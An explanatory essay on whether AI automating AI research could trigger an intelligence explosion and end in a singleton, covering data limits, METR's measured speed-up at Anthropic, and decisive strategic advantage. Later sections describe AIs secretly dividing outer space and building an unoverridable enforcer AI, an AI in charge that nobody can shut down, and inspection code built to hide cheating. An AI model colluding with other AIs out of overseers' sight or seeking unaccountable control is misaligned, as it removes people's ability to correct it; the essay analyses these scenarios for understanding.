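A shortage of data could hold AI back even if a shortage of chips didn't. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will probably grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. People can write worked examples for AI to imitate, but they may struggle to write useful ones for AI that is better than they are.

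In mathematics and programming, companies get round a shortage of data by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory test. The method also uses a lot of chips, so it eases the shortage of data but increases the demand for computing power.

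Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate while the broad ones lag for lack of data. A similar imbalance could stall research. If two steps each account for half the cost of training a model and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most halve the total cost.

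On the other hand, much of the recent progress in software may have come from better data. The Epoch AI essay cites an argument by Beren Millidge that companies have replaced raw web pages with filtered and often machine-written text, aimed at the skills they want. In one early case, a small model, DistilBERT, learned from the outputs of a larger one and kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training computation. That kind of copying can't produce the first model at a new level of ability. But if AI can write better exercises for its successors, a company could make progress without larger training runs, and the evidence about transformers would matter less.

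### Experiments that could settle it

The randomised trial that Ho and Whitfill proposed would vary only researchers' computing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour, but expect this to be expensive. As cheaper substitutes, they suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

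The survey would be easy to run but would reveal little about a ceiling. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 41 percent if ρ is 0, by 40 percent if it is −0.2 and by 37 percent if it is −0.5. No manager could tell these increases apart, though a ρ of 0 implies no ceiling and a ρ of −0.5 implies a ceiling of 4 times the original effort. The differences become obvious only with far more labour. A thousandfold increase raises research effort to 32, 10 and 3.8 times its original level, respectively. Only AI agents could supply that much labour, so they would be a better test for a ceiling than people, as well as a cheaper one.

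In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed randomised trials among the evidence they hoped to see. The closest thing to such a trial is METR's test of AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun. METR gave each agent constant access to a group of H100 chips and a budget of about $10,000. In most runs, the agents spent 70 to 90 percent of the budget on experiments. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training only about 1 and 1.5 percent faster, respectively.

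These agents seem to have run short of good ideas before they ran short of computing power. METR thought the large share spent on experiments reflected wasteful use of chips, and that a more economical set-up would probably not have raised the final speed. The newest models in the test are already out of date, and stronger ones might run short of computing power first.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) offers a hint in the other direction. Across 312 runs, when the same agent and model repeated a task, the runs that used more of their computing budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55. The 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still completed all 40 of their counted experiments, using methods that needed less computing. But the amount of computing used was not assigned at random, and an agent may use more because its search is already going well.

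None of these tests can show whether experiments must grow along with the largest models, the assumption that reversed Whitfill and Wu's result. Theorists have not resolved this either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), one of the newest models of the feedback loop, leaves the role of experiments to future research. AI companies probably have the best evidence, since their records would show how often ideas that worked in small models failed in large ones. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how far limits on computing power and data are slowing their research.

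## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

AI companies now publish some records of how much AI contributes to their research, and a few outsiders have examined private ones. People often quote the figures as if they all measured the same thing, but they bear on four different claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code | A count of how much of the code AI wrote |
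| AI raises a researcher's output | A comparison of similar work with and without AI |
| AI raises the pace of progress | Faster growth in AI ability that extra chips and staff don't explain |
| Progress feeds on itself | Progress that keeps speeding up while chips and staff stay fixed |

Each claim can be true even if the next one is false. AI could write a lot of unneeded code. Researchers could get twice as much done but still have to wait for chips. The pace of progress could double once and then stop increasing.

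### Who writes the code

Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on self-improving AI, says that AI made 91.3 percent of the code changes inside Google DeepMind by September.

These systems still need a lot of direction. Google DeepMind also reports that AI made only 11.9 percent of finished changes almost alone, with fewer than three rounds of instructions from a person. In the other 88.1 percent, people set the direction, corrected the AI or rewrote parts themselves. The 88.1 percent figure probably overstates the human share of the work, because a change that needed three short instructions counts the same as one that a person largely rewrote.

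Anthropic measures the share of research and development work that AI finishes with only high-level supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The two companies define their measures differently, so we can't tell from the figures which is ahead.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, total agent time had been less than total human work time. The figure measures running time, so an agent that spends all day on a bad idea counts as much as one that solves the problem. Researchers were also running the most experiments per person since records began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had grown a lot.

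OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

### What each researcher gets done

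The best way to measure the effect on output is a randomised trial. METR ran one in early 2025, randomly assigning whether experienced software developers could use AI on each task. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. The result is out of date, since the tools were much weaker then and many of the developers were new to them, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

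METR started a second trial in August 2025 but could not get a reliable answer. Many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (METR 2026). These developers probably gained the most from AI, so the trial would have underestimated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered.

The remaining evidence comes from surveys and indirect calculations. In a METR survey from May 2026, the typical respondent said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR expects the speed figure to overstate the gain in value, because people use AI for some tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

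Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out the gain at Anthropic from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors there added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. The simplest economic model then gives

rise in output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The answer might seem to depend on how easily extra code can replace other research work, such as thinking or planning. Kwa found that it hardly does:

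| Ease of replacement (σ) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers who can code faster will spend less time coding and more time on the rest of their research. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must be coding more than eight times as fast. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up would explain the same amount of code.

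The eightfold rise in code also rules out the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which coding and other work are useful only in fixed proportions. With such a bottleneck, code could at most have doubled, because researchers would have had at most twice as much time for other work.

The weak point is that AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's early trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that estimate is very uncertain. Dividing by 1.8 cuts the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the gain in output to about twofold. People also ask AI for things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a chart of all the tasks in a project. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5 times.

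Anthropic's staff give higher figures, typically 4 times in March 2026 and about 12 times with the company's newer internal models. Those answers could be partly right, since AI now helps with more than code, but they have the same weakness as the developers' guesses in 2025.

### Why doubling the pace takes more than doubling output

Progress in AI comes from chips as well as researchers, so making researchers twice as productive doesn't make AI improve twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubled pace. With round numbers, the reasoning is:

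1. Software and growing computing power each supply half of progress. If computing power grows as before, software must improve three times as fast, because ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2.
2. Software research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments. Tripling its pace through labour alone takes 3² = 9 times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the labour needed is greater still.

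Cotra's range for the second step is a speedup of 4 to 9 times, and her rough estimate after the third is 10 times. At that speed, each researcher would do ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than ten times as many researchers because a large team has to coordinate.

Other conversions give very different results. A formula from Ryan Greenblatt, which Kwa uses, implies that a 3.5-fold rise in researcher output would double the pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that it would take about a 5-fold rise. It criticises Anthropic's estimate of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain its staff reported. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, the pace has at least doubled by Greenblatt's formula but barely changed by Anthropic's estimate. Measuring the pace directly avoids having to choose a conversion.

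### A measured doubling at Anthropic

METR has made the most thorough attempt to measure the speedup. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied private data on models, staffing and computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

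The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

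When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. AI was contributing little to research then, but companies began training models to reason at length at about that time.

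METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the new acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, compared with 1.9 times for all factors together. METR thinks other factors contributed more in late 2025.

A rough check using Kwa's code figures agrees with METR that AI could explain most of the recent speed-up but much less of the speed-up in late 2025. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. Taking the square root of each figure and applying Greenblatt's formula gives a pace of about 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8 times the old one. The check doesn't adjust for wordy code, so the true figures may be lower.

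Readers can't check METR's judgement about causes because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. METR took no payment and was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Its conclusion is therefore more credible than a company's own announcement, but still much weaker evidence than a result others can reproduce.

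Anthropic's statements have moved towards METR's estimate. In April it said that AI was well short of doubling its progress. In August its public risk report said "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that a speedup above two was plausible, though Anthropic thought the estimate more likely too high than too low.

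The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and counts it as crossed only if AI plausibly caused the speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says only that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review, thinks the company has crossed it.

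The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also notes that data from the public models alone fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The steady acceleration appears only when METR includes Anthropic's internal models.

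### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

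On 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be doing a large share of the work needed just to keep progress steady. The situation may also have changed since the company collected its figures. But the October account relies on a measured index, while the November one is an executive's judgement. That judgement is partly about how often the company releases models, which can increase without the models improving any faster.

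OpenAI's report measures activity rather than the pace of progress, so it doesn't settle the question. OpenAI says agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but that progress probably won't grow as fast as the report's counts of code and experiments. So the evidence for a doubling comes from one company, and the clearest evidence from another is against it.

### How close progress is to feeding on itself

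Chan and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the gains from automating AI research were still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close. They used the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, which AI reaches when its own contribution is enough to make progress speed up without growth in outside inputs such as human staff and training computation.

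This differs from Anthropic's threshold, which concerns how fast progress is now. In the example based on Cotra's reasoning, progress runs at twice the old rate, with software supplying 1.5 of that and growing computing power the other 0.5. If the company stopped adding chips and staff, progress would at first continue at about 1.5 times the old rate. The company has crossed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration if the better AI would then raise the pace further, despite harder problems and a fixed supply of chips. METR's measurements can't show whether that would happen, because Anthropic's inputs kept growing throughout.

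Crossing the threshold would be necessary for a software intelligence explosion but not sufficient, because the acceleration might be slow or soon end. To show how fast it could be, Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if AI did all the research and the returns, *r*, matched the average of earlier estimates for three areas of AI. The first doubling of software efficiency would take 4.5 months, and each later one would take 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, which would take about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

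The calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power or data, assumes that *r* stays constant, and uses historical estimates that may be too high for a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues' claim that AI is nearing the threshold is therefore a judgement based on mixed evidence.

METR's later assessment somewhat strengthens that judgement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too.

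### The proofs of autumn 2026

The strongest public demonstration of automated research comes from mathematics. Live Science (2026) reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of running time, which one person working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 440 years to match.

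In October, Anthropic and OpenAI each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says an internal model found the central algorithm without human input.

These results weaken two objections to an intelligence explosion. One is that AI can't make the discoveries research needs because it can only recombine what people already know. The other is that thousands of copies would mostly get in one another's way. OpenAI's agents made a major discovery together in days. But nobody outside the company knows how much of their work was duplicated, or whether a thousand agents would have done nearly as well.

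The origin of the approach is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents still did a lot of hard mathematics, but the case would be weaker evidence that AI can choose a promising direction by itself.

AI research is only partly like mathematics. An agent can check a long proof with a proof checker, usually with little compute, but it needs scarce chips to test an idea for training a larger model. METR's agents made small gains in the NanoGPT speedrun, which fits the view that progress in proofs won't carry over fully to machine learning, though those agents used older models.

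Many research decisions have no quick test, such as which problem deserves a year of work or whether a higher benchmark score reflects a more useful model. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it leads to superintelligence.

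In November, Epoch AI gave six AI models real tasks from its own staff's work (*Our latest work*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of AI ability. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies a related problem in science, where AI agents may propose ideas faster than people can check them.

The gap would limit an explosion more if the large gains in AI software depend on judgement than if most gains come from checkable work, such as making training code run faster. The proofs make a burst of progress on checkable problems look much more likely than it did a year ago, but they are weaker evidence that AI can run a whole research programme.

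### What would change the odds

Several observations over the next year or two would make an intelligence explosion look more or less likely:

| What to watch | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| The pace at Anthropic | It rises to three or four times the old rate | It stays near twice the old rate although the AI doing the research keeps improving |
| Progress with a fixed stock of chips | It continues to speed up | It slows within months |
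| Other companies | They measure a similar speed-up and publish the data | Their indexes keep rising at the old rate |
| Work that AI finishes alone | The share approaches 100 percent and includes choosing what to study | The share levels off and people still make the main choices |
| Open-ended tasks | AI meets the standard of a good employee | The gap with checkable tasks keeps growing |
| Small experiments | AI uses them to predict the results of large training runs | Promising ideas keep failing at full scale |

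Progress on a fixed stock of chips would be the most direct evidence, but companies competing to buy more chips are unlikely to provide it voluntarily. The pace of progress at Anthropic is easier to track. If AI keeps getting better at research but that pace stops rising, harder problems or scarce chips must be offsetting AI's extra help.

Outsiders will see any change late. METR notes that measures of progress lag behind events because nobody can score an ability until a model has it. The lag is longer for people who see only released models. Benchmarks may also become less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

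## What counts as a singleton

The last part of the claim is that an intelligence explosion would end in a singleton, with a single decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gives that agency two powers:

- It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, whether from inside or outside.
- It can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

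"Agency" has a broad meaning here. In *Singleton and programming*, an early mailing-list post, Bostrom (1998) explained that a singleton could have one mind or many independent ones, and that the idea had more to do with global efficiency. For example, a wasteful race to colonise space would be incompatible with a singleton. According to the EA Forum's reference entry on the term, humanity need only behave roughly like a coherent agent to count as a singleton.

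The agency can have both powers and seldom use them. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that people hardly notice because it only guarantees a few background conditions, such as security. People could still run competing companies and political parties under such a machine.

### Governments, hegemons, monopolies and superintelligences

A world government is the most familiar kind of singleton. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi adapts Max Weber's definition of the state to define a world government as a body with a monopoly on legitimate force everywhere. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. A singleton could also exist without a government if everyone enforced the same rules on one another.

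A hegemon is a state much stronger than the others. It usually gets its way, but other states keep their own armies and can refuse its demands. A monopoly is the only seller in a market. A company that owned the only AGI would have a monopoly, but it would not be a singleton if the police could still enter its data centres and switch off the machines.

A superintelligence is a kind of mind, while a singleton is a way of organising the world. A world dictatorship run by people of ordinary ability would be a singleton, but three superintelligences that kept one another in check would not.

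### Eight test cases

| Case | Singleton? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic world republic | Yes | It can enforce its laws on every region |
| World dictatorship | Yes | It can defeat any revolt |
| One AI in charge | Yes | Nobody can shut it down or block its plans |
| A single enforced moral code | Sometimes | The code must be detailed enough to coordinate the whole world |
| Convergence on the same values | Sometimes | The people who agree must be able to act together |
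| Treaty with real enforcement | Sometimes | The enforcers must be able to overrule every country on all major matters |
| Copies of one AI model run by rival firms | Usually not | The copies would have to follow a joint policy instead of their firms' orders |
| Dominant state that fears nuclear retaliation | No | It cannot remove the threat |

A world republic can meet the first condition even if its voters could dissolve it, because it would then be ending itself by its own procedure rather than losing to a rebel army. An AI in charge wouldn't need people to rule. LessWrong's *Singleton* points out that a singleton might destroy civilisation on coming to power.

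Nuclear weapons can keep a very strong state from becoming a singleton. Assadi suggests that a nuclear-armed coalition with 5 percent of the world's output might have real leverage over one with the other 95 percent. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

Treaties are harder to classify. A treaty that limits AI chips does not create a singleton if the countries that sign it keep their armies and can expel the inspectors. It would create one if the inspectors commanded forces that could overrule any country and had authority well beyond chips. There is no sharp line between these cases. Assadi, for example, is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation.

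The moral code Bostrom describes requires its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people accept the code and can check whether others follow it, everyone else has a reason to join, so it could spread without a central authority. But a code that only banned theft would not be enough for a singleton, since people who never steal can still race to build weapons.

Bostrom also counts as a singleton a world where all advanced cultures come to share the same values. This stretches the definition, because agreement alone doesn't give anyone the power to stop a newcomer who disagrees. Assadi notes that people with a common goal can also fail to share information or supervise joint work. Shared values therefore seem to qualify only if the people who hold them can also defend them.

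Copies of an AI model may have different goals. If two rival firms each tell a copy to win the same contract for its employer, the copies' aims conflict even though their instructions are identical. One participant in the discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* doubted that it would be easy to cooperate even with a near-copy of oneself, and expected most copies to end up working for the people who created them or worked with them most closely.

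### Routes without an intelligence explosion

A singleton could form slowly among powers of similar strength. International institutions might gain authority over decades, although today they rely mostly on incentives. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has no army, helps countries use nuclear power and withholds that help from countries it finds trying to build bombs in violation of the non-proliferation treaty. Assadi argues that such bodies would have become a world government if they could impose their decisions by force. He also cites Robin Hanson's suggestion that national elites could merge into a global one that works somewhat like a world government. Very different countries already regulate human cloning in similar ways.

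Fear of an arms race could speed this up. Bostrom observes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. Rivals may also have a selfish reason to agree early. While neither side knows who will win, each can give up part of its possible winnings in return for protection if it loses. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a future in which rivals make no such agreement, and the losers have nothing left to bargain with once one power has pulled ahead.

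Enforcement is the main difficulty. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, so they divide the disputed land 60–40 instead of fighting. The favoured country is now stronger and can try to take the rest. Assadi discusses a possible remedy, in which each country deposits a large sum that it forfeits if it breaks the agreement. Shulman's proposed joint inspection teams of copied minds would be another.

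Governments are still far from any such agreement on AI. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, described plans for talks between the United States and China but cited a report that the AI discussion would not happen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead the American side, had just said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

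Powerful AIs might reach agreement more easily. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because each hides information from the other. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but find it harder to make managers and staff serve the owners' interests. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could build a third AI to pursue the goals of both.

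LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes an example by Scott Alexander. One AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another wants to fill it with thumbtacks. Both know that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could replace themselves with a single AI that wants a 60–40 mix. If a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, fighting would give them expected shares of

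0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32,

while merging would give them 0.6 and 0.4. After a merger there is also no separate party that could come back for the rest.

In the scenario in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, two AIs with aims of their own and a third that serves the United States agree to divide outer space between them. They design a fourth AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both this secret deal and a public treaty on AI. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. The treaty countries shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power for the first few months.

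If nobody can override Consensus-1, it has both of Bostrom's powers, even though none of the three AIs has defeated the others. This scenario includes an intelligence explosion, but the bargain depends on the AIs' ability to check and bind one another, so AIs that improved gradually over thirty years could make the same kind of bargain.

The AIs might not be able to check one another well enough. Some writers expect them to prove their intentions by sharing their code, but Assadi warns that a trained network may be about as hard to read as a brain. Even ordinary code can hide cheating. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write arms-inspection software that would look honest to experts but approve fake warheads. The winning program changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material would pass. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the three AIs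 are never entirely sure that they have built their deal into Consensus-1's goals.

### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks this is more likely true than not. The hypothesis has no deadline and doesn't depend on AI, so it could be true even if an intelligence explosion left several rival powers in place for centuries.

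One of Bostrom's reasons is that political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international organisations. Another is that better surveillance, reliable lie detection and mind control could make it easier to govern everyone. A breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) could also let one group stop others from catching up. If arms races and similar problems become more alarming, more people may want a singleton to deal with them.

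The historical trend is real but slow. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measured it with historical atlases. To give large states more weight than small ones, Taagepera used an "effective number" of states:

N = A² / (A₁² + A₂² + A₃² + …)

where *A* is the world's total land area (without Antarctica) and *A₁*, *A₂* and so on are the areas of the separate states. Four equal states give an *N* of 4. If one state has 97 percent of the land and three others have 1 percent each, *N* is only about 1.06. Over 5,000 years, *N* fell from close to a million to 24. If the trend continues, there will be a single state around the year 4000. Gleditsch, in a review of a later book on the same subject, reports a projected date of 4616. Neither date supports a forecast for this century.

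The trend toward larger states has also reversed. *The Incredible Shrinking State* (Lake and O'Mahony, 2004) found that the average state nearly doubled in size between 1816 and 1876 and then shrank over the twentieth century. *Nationalism and the puzzle of reversing state size* (Cederman, Girardin and Muller-Crepon, 2023) attributes the decline mainly to ethnic nationalism. The United Nations had 60 members in 1950 and more than 180 in 2000. Gleditsch expects large states to split more often than they expand, partly because countries have largely refused to accept conquest since 1945.

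Bostrom could reply that international organisations grew while states were shrinking. But most of these organisations can't force their members to do anything, so their growth is weak evidence of a move towards a single authority.

Bostrom concedes that cryptography might prevent some singletons, because people who can communicate and trade in secret are harder to control centrally. Cryptography could also help a singleton form by agreement. Assadi discusses cryptographic methods that might one day let a country prove it could strike back after a nuclear attack without revealing where its weapons are. Rivals who could give such proofs would find it easier to make a deal.

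Distance is another obstacle. A signal takes between 4 and 24 minutes to reach Mars, as The Space Review notes, so a government on Earth could not manage an emergency there. Empires once governed colonies when letters took months by ship, but many of those colonies broke away. A signal to the nearest star other than the Sun would take more than four years. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes putting a surveillance AI on each spacecraft, so that enforcement wouldn't have to wait for orders from home. Under Bostrom's definition, settlements too far apart to affect one another can each have their own singleton.

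### Merits and dangers

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that some problems may be unsolvable while many independent powers remain. His examples are arms races, a wasteful race into space, a technological leader that robs or harms everyone else, and evolutionary pressure towards a future nobody wants.

The spread of farming shows how the last of these can happen. According to Assadi, early farmers had poorer nutrition and more disease than hunter-gatherers. But farmland fed more people, so farming groups tended to win fights over land. After thousands of years, nearly everyone farmed, although nobody had chosen that outcome for the world.

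People can sometimes solve such problems without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for numbered places and moving along one place each day, and they enforced the rules themselves. Countries have also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Assadi argues that strong cooperation of this kind, or technology that greatly favours defence over attack, might make a world government unnecessary. Cooperation would be harder in an AI arms race, because a country that cheated on a treaty might gain power over all the others, which is far more than a fisher at Alanya could gain by cheating.

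The greatest danger of a singleton is that it might be a bad one. When one country ruins its economy, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, and reformers can copy what works elsewhere. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce this risk. A singleton might also need expensive extra layers of bureaucracy. Trying to create one by force could start a war, and trying to prevent one could also be dangerous.

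### Whether a singleton could last

Large states in Taagepera's data spent a median of 130 years at more than half their peak size, and that figure has not changed in 5,000 years. But many of those states fell to outside rivals, which a singleton would not have. Bostrom thinks that with good enough surveillance, mind control and other security technology, a singleton might last forever.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values, and to run institutions that pursued those values for millions or even trillions of years. Assadi, who cites their work, gives several reasons. Human rulers die and their successors often disagree with them, but an AGI need not age. It could repair damaged information with digital error correction. If its goals drifted, it might be possible to restore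 an earlier version.

A singleton could last without locking in its values. For example, a world republic might survive for a million years while its voters kept changing its laws. *What is lock-in?* reports Riedel's definition of lock-in, which requires an AGI singleton whose values stay the same.

A singleton would have to be extremely reliable to last a million years. If its chance of collapsing is the same every year, a median life of 130 years implies a yearly chance of about 0.5 percent. Even odds of lasting a million years would require a yearly chance of about 1 in 1.4 million, roughly 7,700 times lower. Error correction could plausibly protect stored instructions that well. But an institution also has to apply its instructions to situations its founders never imagined, and nobody knows how to make that equally reliable.

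Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he named this kind of lock-in as a weak point of his case, calling his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and saying that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* goes into much more detail, but its case for stability assumes that people can build an AGI that reliably pursues the goals they choose.

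## How a lead in AI might turn into sole control

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom linked the intelligence explosion to a singleton through what he called a decisive strategic advantage. This is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. The argument that one AI project could gain such a lead, and keep it, has four steps:

1. One project is ahead when AI takes over AI research.
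2. Self-improvement widens its lead.
3. The project turns its AI's ability into economic, military or political power.
4. It uses that power to stop everyone else from catching up.

If any step fails, the world probably keeps several independent powers, even after an intelligence explosion.

### How large the leads are

Bostrom found that the leading project in past technology races was often a few months to a few years ahead of the next, according to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading group guide to his chapter. Leads were shorter among AI models released in 2026. On 28 October, the independent tester Artificial Analysis announced that *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* in its index of AI ability. Three weeks later, in a post on Google's next model, the tester ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the first two places. The best models that anyone can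 download trail these by some months.

Released models may be a poor guide to how advanced the companies are. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. That is a gap between the companies and everyone else, and it doesn't show that either company leads the other. Their refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis suggest that they are close, since Anthropic's internal model found the central algorithm on 16 October and OpenAI released its own refutation on 26 October. But this is one result, in a field where AI is unusually strong.

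METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If its rivals had kept to the old pace, Anthropic would have gained about a month on them every month. Yet a Google model held first place in late October. Perhaps the rivals sped up too, or Anthropic's gains were mostly in unreleased models, or METR's estimate is too high.

### How self-improvement would widen a lead

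If ability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's advantage over the follower is

ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

If ability doubles every six months, a project three months ahead has 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times the follower's ability, and that ratio stays the same over time. If ability doubles every two weeks and the follower is still three months behind, the lead equals 6.5 doublings, and the ratio is about 90.

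To see how the gap opens, suppose ability doubles every six months until a project's AI can take over its research, and every two weeks after that. The leader reaches this point 13 weeks before the follower. Counting ability at that point as 1:

| Weeks since the leader's AI took over | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.79 | 5 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.88 | 18 |
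| 13 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
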